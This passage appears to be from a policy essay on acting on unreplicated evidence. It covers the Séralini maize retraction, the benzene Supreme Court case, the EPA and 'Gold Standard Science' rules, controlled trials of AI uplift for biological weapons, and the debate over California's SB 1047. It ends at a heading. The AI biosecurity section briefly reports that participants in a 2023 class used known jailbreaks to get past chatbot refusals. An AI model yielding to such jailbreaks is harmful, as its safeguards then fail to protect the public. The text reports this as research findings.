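The French promise was the best of the three responses. It was an if-then rule, an advance agreement that a specified finding would trigger a specified response. The reviews did not confirm the results, and Europe did not ban the maize. Kenya acted first and had no agreed way to end its ban. After the retraction, Business Daily Africa's *Journal retracts article that linked GMO food to cancer* quoted the head of a seed traders' association, who wanted the ban lifted to avert a food crisis after a poor maize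 harvest. The government had appointed a task force on the issue, but the cabinet did not lift the ban until October 2022, during a severe drought. Opponents then went to court, and judges suspended imports while they heard the cases. Russia went further in 2016 and banned growing genetically modified crops, for reasons that had little to do with this study.

The EU-funded G-TwYST project reported a proper repetition in 2018. It fed NK603 to rats for two years, with 50 of each sex per group in its cancer study, and reported no harmful effects. But Kenya did not need to wait six years to learn that the original evidence was weak. EFSA had said so before the Kenyan cabinet acted, and the small number of rats in the original study was enough to show it.

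Séralini's supporters had a reasonable complaint about the 90-day tests. The study was a fair reason to fund a longer and larger one, as the European Union did, but not to ban a staple food.

### Benzene and significant risk

The evidence against benzene was much stronger. By the 1970s several studies had shown that workers who breathed high concentrations of this industrial chemical were more likely to develop leukaemia. But nobody had measured the danger at 10 parts per million (ppm), the legal limit in American workplaces. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit to 1 ppm. It assumed that no exposure to a cancer-causing chemical is safe unless proven otherwise, so it chose the lowest level that industry could feasibly reach. OSHA expected the rule to cost hundreds of millions of dollars but did not estimate how many cancers it would prevent, writing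 only that the number "may be appreciable".

Industry sued, and in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices struck down the new limit, though only four, the plurality, agreed on the main reasons. The plurality held that OSHA must find that existing exposure levels pose a significant risk before setting a limit. It did not accept that a workplace is unsafe merely because some risk exists.

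People who want regulators to wait for numbers often cite the decision, but the plurality asked for less than they suggest. It said the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and OSHA did not need "anything approaching scientific certainty". OSHA could use cautious assumptions about cancer as long as reputable scientists supported them, and could err on the side of overprotecting workers. The plurality considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water plainly not significant, but said a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour. It left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between the two.

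The plurality also required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. This differs from asking whether a rule is worth its cost. Suppose an official thinks an alarming AI finding has a 40% chance of being real, and that if it is, the yearly chance of disaster is 4%. The overall chance is 1.6% a year, well above the 1% that justified the licence in the earlier example. Under the benzene test, the official still could not impose the licence, because the finding is probably false. The test suits a repeated harm of moderate size better than an unlikely catastrophe.

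Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters on the U.S. Supreme Court, accused the plurality of ignoring the plain meaning of the law and putting "the burden of medical uncertainty" on American workers. Justice Lewis Powell, who voted with the majority, was more willing than the plurality to believe that OSHA had found a significant risk. He reasoned that an agency must consider a hazard significant if it thinks the hazard justifies spending hundreds of millions of dollars, but he concluded that OSHA lacked the evidence to support that finding.

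In 1987 OSHA issued the same limit again, this time with the risk estimates it had lacked before. It estimated that among 1,000 workers exposed to 10 ppm throughout their careers, benzene would cause about 95 extra deaths from leukaemia, compared with about 10 at 1 ppm. The risk at the old limit was therefore nearly a hundred times the level that the plurality thought a reasonable person might act on. The public health researchers William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan later estimated that exposures above 1 ppm during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukaemia.

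During the delay, OSHA developed a better justification for the same rule. It also learned to estimate risks before setting limits, which may have spared industry some pointless rules, though nobody has measured that benefit. The case gives the evidence-threshold view mixed support. OSHA was able to meet the standard of evidence for a real danger, but people went on breathing benzene until it did.

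Under the significant-risk test, evidence too weak to justify an exposure limit can still justify health checks that protect workers and produce better evidence. A Department of Justice brief describes a smaller dispute, over dust in cottonseed oil mills. OSHA found too little evidence of significant risk to set a limit there, but the medical experts unanimously recommended regular health checks, partly to protect the workers most sensitive to the dust and partly to find out how large the risk was. OSHA required the checks, and a federal appeals court upheld them in 1987.

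### Reproducibility as a legal demand

Under the benzene test, an agency has to show how large a risk is. Two later American policies concern whether others can check the science behind a rule.

In 2018 the EPA proposed basing its major rules only on studies whose underlying data were public enough for outsiders to validate the results. Nearly seventy medical, academic and scientific groups objected in COSSA's *Public health, medical, academic, and scientific groups oppose EPA transparency rule* (2018). They supported open data in general but pointed out that researchers often cannot publish raw data without exposing confidential patient information.

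In *All science should inform policy and regulation*, Ioannidis (2018) argued that a rule discarding studies without shared raw data or full outside reanalysis would leave regulators with "opinion and whim". The objection carried weight because John Ioannidis is best known for arguing that most published research findings are false. He reported that none of 268 biomedical papers sampled from 2000 to 2014 had shared all their raw data, and guessed that outsiders had fully reanalysed fewer than one study in a thousand. Some gaps in the evidence are also unavoidable, since researchers cannot ethically assign people at random to breathe something harmful.

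Ioannidis's favourite counterexample is the Harvard Six Cities study of air pollution. An independent institute reanalysed the study's confidential data in detail, and some of the institute's funders may have hoped for the opposite result. Confidential evidence can therefore still be subjected to a hostile check if someone trustworthy gets access to it.

The EPA softened the rule before finishing it. The final version, *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), said only that the agency would "give greater consideration" to studies whose data on dose and effect were available for independent validation, and it accepted restricted access for private data. It also said that it did not exclude any study outright. The EPA could still use an older study whose data had been lost, but it would have to give the study less weight or get an exemption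 from the agency's head, a political appointee.

The rule never took effect. The EPA had issued it under a power to manage its own internal procedures, but a federal court in Montana ruled on 27 January 2021 that it was not procedural. The court reasoned that by dictating how the agency must weigh evidence, the rule determined "outcomes rather than process", in the words of the EPA notice that removed it. The EPA, by then under a new president, asked the court to cancel the rule, and the court did so on 1 February without deciding whether the policy was scientifically sound. Its reasoning also applies to AI, because a law requiring an agency to discount unreplicated tests would look procedural but would decide the outcome of many disputes in advance.

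In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which lists nine tenets for research that federal agencies fund or use, including that science should be reproducible and open about error and uncertainty. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, or OSTP (2025), then issued guidance that separates replicability from reproducibility. Under that guidance, a finding is replicable if the same methods and conditions give the same result, and reproducible if several methods give consistent results. The 2021 rule had required neither. Its first draft referred to data that would let the public "replicate" findings, but the EPA later changed the word to "reanalyze". Goldman and Silbergeld (2013), in *Access to Chemical Data Used in Regulatory Decision Making*, had already accused others of blurring that distinction.

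Applied to the water town case, the three demands differ a great deal:

| Demand | Where it appears | What it would mean for the water test |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | EPA rule, 2021 | Another team recounts the successes in the original transcripts |
| Replicability | OSTP guidance, 2025 | Another team runs the same prompt and tools on the same model |
| Reproducibility | OSTP guidance, 2025 | Other teams try different alarms, prompts and settings |

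If a legislator wrote "reproducible" into an AI law without choosing among these demands, whoever enforces the law would have to choose. The last demand is the most informative and takes the longest to meet. The first can be met even after the developer has withdrawn the model.

OSTP also tells agencies to discourage "speculative claims or extrapolations that extend well beyond the data's scope", especially in regulation. If agencies had applied that instruction strictly in 1976, it would have counted against the ozone prediction, which extrapolated from laboratory reactions to the whole stratosphere.

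The order is still in force in 2026, though agencies are some way from applying it uniformly. EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), published in September, says that the agency is still developing ways to measure compliance and a general training course for its staff. The most concrete step it reports is a proposal to adopt the order's definition of "weight of scientific evidence" when evaluating chemicals already on sale. Under that definition, an agency judges each piece of relevant information by its quality and then combines them, so it need not discard an unreplicated study. The American Institute of Physics found that agencies' plans mostly build on their existing practices.

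Critics worry more about how officials will use the order than about its wording. Mother Jones' *The Problem With Trump Promoting "Gold Standard Science"* (2026) concedes that the order imposes no single method, but warns that agencies may come to favour certain methods whatever the question. It notes that medicine also relies on case reports and on monitoring drugs after they go on sale. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression*, say that agencies have already cited the standard as a reason to remove scientific information from public view. Political appointees enforce the order, which OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, defends as democratic oversight of taxpayer-funded research. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that supports the order, argues in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order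 directly confronts the reproducibility crisis* that the public should be able to assess the science behind costly rules.

The most useful suggestion came from seven researchers and journal editors, several of whom have long campaigned for reproducible science. In *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science*, Lupia, Goodman and colleagues (2025) advise agencies to apply the nine tenets of gold standard science mainly to bodies of evidence and less to individual studies. The studies linking smoking to lung cancer pass as a group, even though each might fail some of the tenets. Lupia and colleagues also want critics of a finding to meet the same standard as the researchers who reported it. In AI, that standard would apply to companies' unreplicated assurances of safety.

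### Applying the cases to AI

Regulators could check the ozone theory before the harm appeared because it consisted of chemical reactions that other laboratories could measure. There is no comparable theory for AI, but researchers can often separately test the steps by which an AI system might cause harm. A regulator could ask an outside team to run those tests, much as the US government relied on the National Academy of Sciences for CFCs.

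Benzene and NK603 also stayed the same while scientists studied them. A 1970s measurement of benzene's leukaemia risk was still useful in 1987, and G-TwYST tested the same maize that Séralini had. But a developer may replace an AI model within months, so a replication that took six years would describe a product nobody used any more. This weakens the case both for waiting for replication and for making a lasting rule based on one model's behaviour.

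The losses caused by caution also vary. Spray makers could use other propellants, while Kenya gave up a possible source of food. The loss from withdrawing an AI model would depend on how easily its users could switch to a competitor's.

These cases do not show how often unreplicated warnings are right, because people remember the unusual ones. Suppose that 20 of every 100 such warnings are correct, and that writers retell half of the correct ones but only one in twenty of the false ones. Readers would hear about ten correct warnings and four false ones, and would conclude that 71% are correct instead of 20%. Advocates of precaution select cases in this way when they cite tobacco and fossil fuels, and their opponents do the same with a different list. Successful precaution can also prevent the harm that would have shown it was needed. If every country had given up CFCs in 1975, the Antarctic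 ozone hole might never have formed, and some people would now cite the ban as an overreaction.

A remembered case, like a single demonstration, does not show how often something happens. A better study would start with a complete list, such as every petition the Consumer Product Safety Commission received in 1975, and follow each one to see whether the danger was real and how much the agency's response cost.

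## AI and biological weapons: from testimony to controlled trials

In 2023 researchers, executives and campaigners warned that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons. Unlike most warnings about AI, this one has since been tested by other researchers in controlled trials. These trials measure "uplift", or how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Uplift is only part of marginal risk, which also depends on how many people would want to try.

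### Three warnings in 2023

In a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three groups of three or four people without a scientific background spent an hour asking chatbots for help causing a pandemic. The chatbots named viruses that experts consider possible pandemic threats and gave general advice on obtaining them. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* that language models would make such agents "widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

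The paper acknowledges that the class was a qualitative exercise without detailed records, and that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process. No group worked without a chatbot, participants could also use search engines, and nobody tried out the advice, so the exercise could not measure uplift. It did show that the chatbots' safeguards were weak. The chatbots answered most questions freely, and two groups used known jailbreaks to get past the occasional refusal. That finding needed no comparison group, and it was a good reason for the paper's recommendation that outside experts test models before release.

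Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he said that Anthropic and biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether models could supply knowledge that would-be attackers cannot find on Google or in textbooks. They found that models could fill in some of the difficult steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". From this, Amodei extrapolated a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years unless somebody put safeguards in place.

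Amodei's claim was about marginal risk, because it compared models with search engines and textbooks. But the senators could not check the comparison. Amodei only outlined the results, offered private briefings, and said that the officials Anthropic had already briefed found the results "disquieting". Secrecy is reasonable for this subject, but it meant the public had only the company's description of its own unpublished test.

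Amodei's extrapolation was weaker evidence than the test. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms became twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these figures together, as he suggested, gives growth of about 30-fold to 8,000-fold over two to three years. That is good evidence that models would improve, but it doesn't show how much improvement a novice would need to succeed in a laboratory.

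Senators from both parties expressed alarm, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023). Amodei asked them to secure the supply chain for AI chips and models, require new models to pass safety tests before release, and fund research on measurement. He acknowledged that strict tests might slow AI development substantially.

The third warning came at a closed-door Senate forum that September. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said that engineers had got Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released publicly, to explain how to make a biological weapon. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied that the information was already online. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), Harris discussed what it was like to criticise Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg.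 Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees* reports that people in the room laughed at the reply.

Harris had described a single demonstration with no comparison group. Zuckerberg fairly asked for a comparison, but he also made an untested claim. Dangerous information may be online but useless to a novice who cannot find it, understand it or tell it from nonsense. A trial could have tested both men's claims by giving some people internet access and others internet access plus a model.

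### The first comparisons

RAND, a research organisation, and OpenAI published such trials in January 2024. RAND asked 15 teams to plan a hypothetical biological attack and randomly assigned each to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time.

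OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students and gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons.

These trials supported Zuckerberg's side of the argument, at least for the models of 2023. However, the trial with 15 teams could have detected only a very large effect, and OpenAI's larger trial found small gains that might have been real. A legislator could fairly have concluded that the models then available gave little help with planning, but neither trial tested laboratory work or Amodei's forecast about later models.

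### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to release a new model, Claude Opus 4. The company had run a trial in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), one group had only basic internet resources, another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

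*Claude 4*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's technical report, gives average scores of 25% without the model and 63% with it, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. The ratio is about 2.5, below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its limit for acceptable risk. But within those margins the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, so the trial could not show whether the model was above or below the limit.

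Anthropic released the model with stricter protections. It wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed them, but "could not rule out the need". The protections were for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also relied on the model's higher scores in other tests and on outside testers, some of whom thought the model was qualitatively different from earlier ones.

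Anthropic's own policy required this treatment of uncertainty. The company's announcement said that stronger protections apply if a model reaches a danger threshold, or if the company has not yet shown that the model is sufficiently far below it. The developer therefore had to show that a model was safe enough to do without the protections, whereas the evidence-threshold view requires them only after somebody shows that the model is dangerous. An inconclusive trial would lead to stronger protections under Anthropic's policy but no new ones under the evidence-threshold view.

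Reversing the burden of proof also changes what a developer gains from a weak test. A trial with eight people in each group will miss most real effects, which helps a developer who would rather not find danger when critics have to prove it. If the developer has to prove safety instead, the trial's margin of error will almost always include a worrying result, so a developer who wanted to drop the safeguards would have to pay for a bigger study.

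Anthropic reversed the burden of proof only for safeguards and still released the model. It added a filter that blocked a narrow range of answers about biological weapons, along with more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. It expected the filter to block some legitimate questions and moderately increase computing costs, and said it might remove the protections if later tests showed they were unnecessary.

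OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for stronger safeguards, but it applied them anyway. It reasoned, sensibly, that each new model was only slightly more capable than the last, and that these small gains could add up to take a model past the threshold.

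OpenAI's evidence came mostly from tests of the model and experts' opinions. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could considerably help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, but that an inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgement. They also said that some of its mistakes could set even a semi-experienced user back by months.

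Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought releasing the product without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible." The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised the decision in its *Risky Business* as an example for other developers. OpenAI made the same decision for GPT-5 and described it in almost the same words.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, questioned whether the companies' tests measured the danger that an amateur could develop a bioweapon. Both companies also chose their own thresholds and judged their own results. The reversed burden applied only to developers who had accepted it, and others can avoid an awkward result by not running the trial. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic.

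### The trials of 2026

Much larger studies appeared in 2026. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues put novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks and gave them tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on computer-based biology problems (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon at the time, asked people with a little scientific training to plan hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer Reflection ran a small planning trial before releasing its Beam model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

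| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | Internet only | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices at computers | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 people planning a biological attack | Internet only | No gain that met the study's standard for material uplift |
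| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small group of novices planning | Another model, Kimi K3 | No statistically significant difference |

The laboratory trial is the most informative about real ability, but its main result depends on only nine successes. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, respectively. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

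Other measurements from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. Participants with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at the task of keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of those without AI (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than one planned in advance.

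Suppose a regulator had decided that a doubling of success would justify stronger safeguards. Two officials could agree on every number in the paper and still reach opposite decisions because they disagree about whether danger or safety has to be proved. An official who wanted proof of danger would leave the rules alone because the interval includes 1, meaning no effect, while one who wanted proof of safety would require the safeguards because it also includes values above 2.

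Biologists and specialist forecasters predicted that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. The novices' experiences of AI were quite different from what these forecasts suggested. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

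The results on computer-based tasks were much more alarming. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and Zhang and colleagues found that they sometimes did better than experts. This is strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot adds nothing because its information is already online. But answering questions correctly is only part of making a weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the two studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

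A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing a task and can't easily get from text. If so, better chatbots might not help novices much. But a reanalysis of the laboratory trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), found that bad advice was also a large part of the problem. It looked at one task with a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants with AI as getting that step right, of whom only 12 completed the task. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan. The success rate among those who reached the practical work with a workable plan was therefore about 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

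Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes behind those failures and handle poorly written questions better. They expect new trials could find more uplift. But the 41% success rate may overstate how well the other novices would have done with the right plan, because those who chose it may also have been more able.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue more broadly that lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard, since the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic skills. Automation might also reduce the need for those skills. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a simulated test, using harmless stand-in organisms, of how much laboratory work OpenAI's model can do by itself. The test addresses a danger that trials of novices miss, although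 a simulation cannot show that the work would succeed in practice.

In the Amazon study, a gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they improved an existing one. The results for biological weapons were the least concerning of the four kinds of weapon. The only material gain was for radiological weapons. Amazon changed the model's training and filters before release, and the revised model no longer crossed the threshold in a repeat test.

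The experts who graded the biology plans disagreed widely. Scientists gave an AI-assisted plan an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while specialists in terrorism and security gave it 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues compared the lower number with their 4% threshold, so the plans passed, but the higher number would have put them well over it. A reader told only that the plans were below the threshold would not know that this depended on which group's estimate the study used. Neither number measures uplift, because both are for plans made with the model's help.

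In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection concludes that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 offers novices material help, a stronger conclusion than its evidence supports. The report describes the sample as small and the result as not statistically significant, with one participant's score far from the rest. Comparing two models can show which helps more, but showing that neither helps requires a group that uses neither. Like the early warnings, Reflection's conclusion rests on a small, unrepeated test, though this time the test is used as evidence of safety.

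AI help for trained biologists may matter more than help for novices, since trained biologists start much closer to success. *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology planning trial in which average scores ranged from 0.27 without AI to 0.68 with the most capable configuration of the model. Although the uplift was large, the plans made with Mythos Preview would probably have failed, because participants using it still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using an older Claude model.

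### How the early warnings have held up

Soice and colleagues were right that chatbots would give untrained people access to specialist knowledge, and the computer-based trial has now measured how much. Their larger claim, that people with little laboratory training would gain wide access to pandemic agents, went well beyond what an hour in a classroom could show. Two years later, with stronger models that had no safety filters, almost all the novices in the laboratory trial failed to complete even the stand-in tasks. They also didn't have to do some of the hardest parts, such as finding materials and setting up a laboratory.

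Harris's demonstration may well have been accurate, but no research published since shows that Llama 2 gave attackers much help, and the RAND trial suggests that models of that generation did not. Zuckerberg was therefore probably closer to the truth about Llama 2, although "it's already online" has become a poor answer for newer models.

Amodei's forecast is harder to judge. It covered July 2025 to July 2026 and concerned what models could do without safeguards, so the absence of an attack does not refute it. The laboratory trial is a fairly direct test because it took place at the start of that period and used models without safety filters. Their help was still incomplete and unreliable, as it had been in 2023. Models had improved by the end of the period, and *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent progress was concentrated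 in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. On the evidence so far, the forecast looks too early for novices and remains unresolved for people with training.

There is also a little evidence from real use. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Five cases that one company chose to publish cannot show how common such use is, or whether Claude made any of it more likely to succeed.

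Answering the open question about novices would require another, larger laboratory trial with current models. If 6.6% succeed without AI, a study would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. It would also have to be quick. Their trial ended in August 2025, the results appeared in February 2026, and the reanalysis that changed how to interpret them came out in November 2026, when the models they had tested were more than a year old.

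## State laws on frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes, in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Bustamante records final votes of 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. The controlled trials of chatbots and biological weapons published by then had found no statistically significant benefit to users. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. California enacted a weaker law on the same subject, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed.

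### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, along with expensive modifications of them. The bill was aimed at "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a lightly supervised AI system doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

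Most of the bill's rules covered process. Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous capabilities. Before release, the developer would have had to run the tests and keep records with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The developer would also have had to report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it or having reasonable grounds to believe it had happened.

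The main substantive rule banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm. The legislature did not define an unreasonable risk or attach a probability to it. A court judging a developer's care could have considered how rigorously the developer had investigated the danger and how its protocol compared with its competitors'. The Attorney General could therefore have used a single demonstration in a lawsuit, but nobody could have known in advance whether a judge would find it sufficient.

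The bill accounted roughly for marginal risk by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other sources. The exclusion would not have covered information that was online but that ordinary people could not reasonably get.

### Letters for and against

On 7 August 2024, three computer scientists, two of them Turing Award winners, and a law professor wrote to California's leaders about the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they called it "the bare minimum" for effective regulation. They acknowledged that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but judged them "probable and significant enough" to make safety tests and precautions necessary. They cited no test or measurement, so readers had to rely on their expertise.

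They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This is a fair point about liability, since a company never pays for a disaster that never happens, but tests and audits cost money even if the danger is imaginary. Their better argument was that the bill responded to uncertain risks with modest measures, because it required no licence and relied on companies' own assessments.

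Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, opposed the bill the same day in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She signed it alone, though colleagues joined later letters. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" from advanced models in the form of mass casualties or weapons, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. Her source was the study of open models by Kapoor and colleagues.

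The study by Kapoor and colleagues supports a narrower claim, that most earlier research had not assessed marginal risk. That is no reason to think the risk is small. Lofgren had better support for saying that the science of testing was immature. Developers had no standard evaluations for determining with confidence whether a model could cause critical harm, and the bill relied on official guidance that did not yet exist.

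Four days later, Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, called the risks well documented. His evidence was OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4, federal guidance, Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony, and press reports about experts who had tested chatbots. One tester had told a reporter that the tools had gone from useless to "quite good" in a year. Nearly all of this was opinion or unreplicated work. Neither Wiener nor Lofgren cited the RAND and OpenAI trials, which would have helped Lofgren's case.

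Wiener answered the objection that the science was immature by saying that legislators who insist on waiting for completely clear standards will "never enact any legislation at all". This exaggerates, but Lofgren had urged further study without saying when it should end or what finding would justify legislation.

Wiener then amended the bill, but Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly speaker on 19 August that there was still a "lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law at this time". On the same evidence, they supported the bill's protection for whistleblowers and welcomed its new public reporting rules, which would make the models' "true risks" clearer. For biological and similar weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools that an attacker would need.

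Six other California representatives had joined them in writing to Newsom. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their argument that developers cannot completely control what people do with their products. An industry coalition went further, dismissing the harms as theoretical, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*.

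In July, Anthropic asked legislators to replace "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with a deterrence model, which would let companies design their own safety protocols. After the amendments, it still worried that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm had occurred (Anthropic, 2024). Deterrence avoids the evidence dilemma because a court can wait for the harm and then examine its cause. But it works badly for the largest disasters, since no company could pay for a loss of $1 trillion.

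### The standard in Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. But he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and wrote that any California-only approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science".

A trajectory analysis is presumably a forecast from measured trends. This is a lower standard than many opponents of the bill wanted, because it does not require an injury, a replication or a probability. Amodei's forecast from the growth in chips and algorithms would have been a crude attempt to meet it. Elsewhere in the message, however, Newsom referred to "actual risks", "demonstrable risks" and "known risks", which suggest a stricter standard. A legislator who wanted to satisfy him could not tell from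 the message whether a steady rise in test scores would be enough, or who should measure it.

Newsom also objected to regulating models by their size. He argued that a rule for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He gave no evidence that they were, although he was asking the legislature to rely on more than a possibility. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards even to basic functions.

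Lofgren praised the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and said that rules for AI risk should rest on "empirical data". Wiener, in a statement on the California State Senate website, rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. Lofgren used "empirical" to mean data on harm, while Wiener applied it to the experts' reports he had offered about what models could do.

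### The expert report of June 2025

After the veto, Newsom convened academics and other experts to advise the state. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, lists Rishi Bommasani first. He had also led the 2024 statement calling for strong evidence before "highly committal policy".

The working group drew on evidence from empirical research, history and simulations, according to the Harvard Kennedy School's summary, and did not require anyone to observe the harm first. The group pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. The comparison is only partly fair, because AI has no theory as reliable as nuclear physics.

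The group also counted developers' own test results, including reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that their models were becoming more capable in weapons-related areas. Outsiders had replicated few of these results. They still deserve some weight, because a company that reports a danger in its own product risks stricter rules and lost sales. But they are weaker as measurements, because each company chose its own tests and thresholds.

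After accepting such evidence, the group recommended modest measures and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) describes the aim as "evidence-based" legislation that balances safety and innovation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists the group's near-term priorities as transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which are ways to get more evidence. The group therefore justified acting before harm partly by proposing rules that would be useful even if the feared harm never came.

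### SB 53 and the lone demonstration

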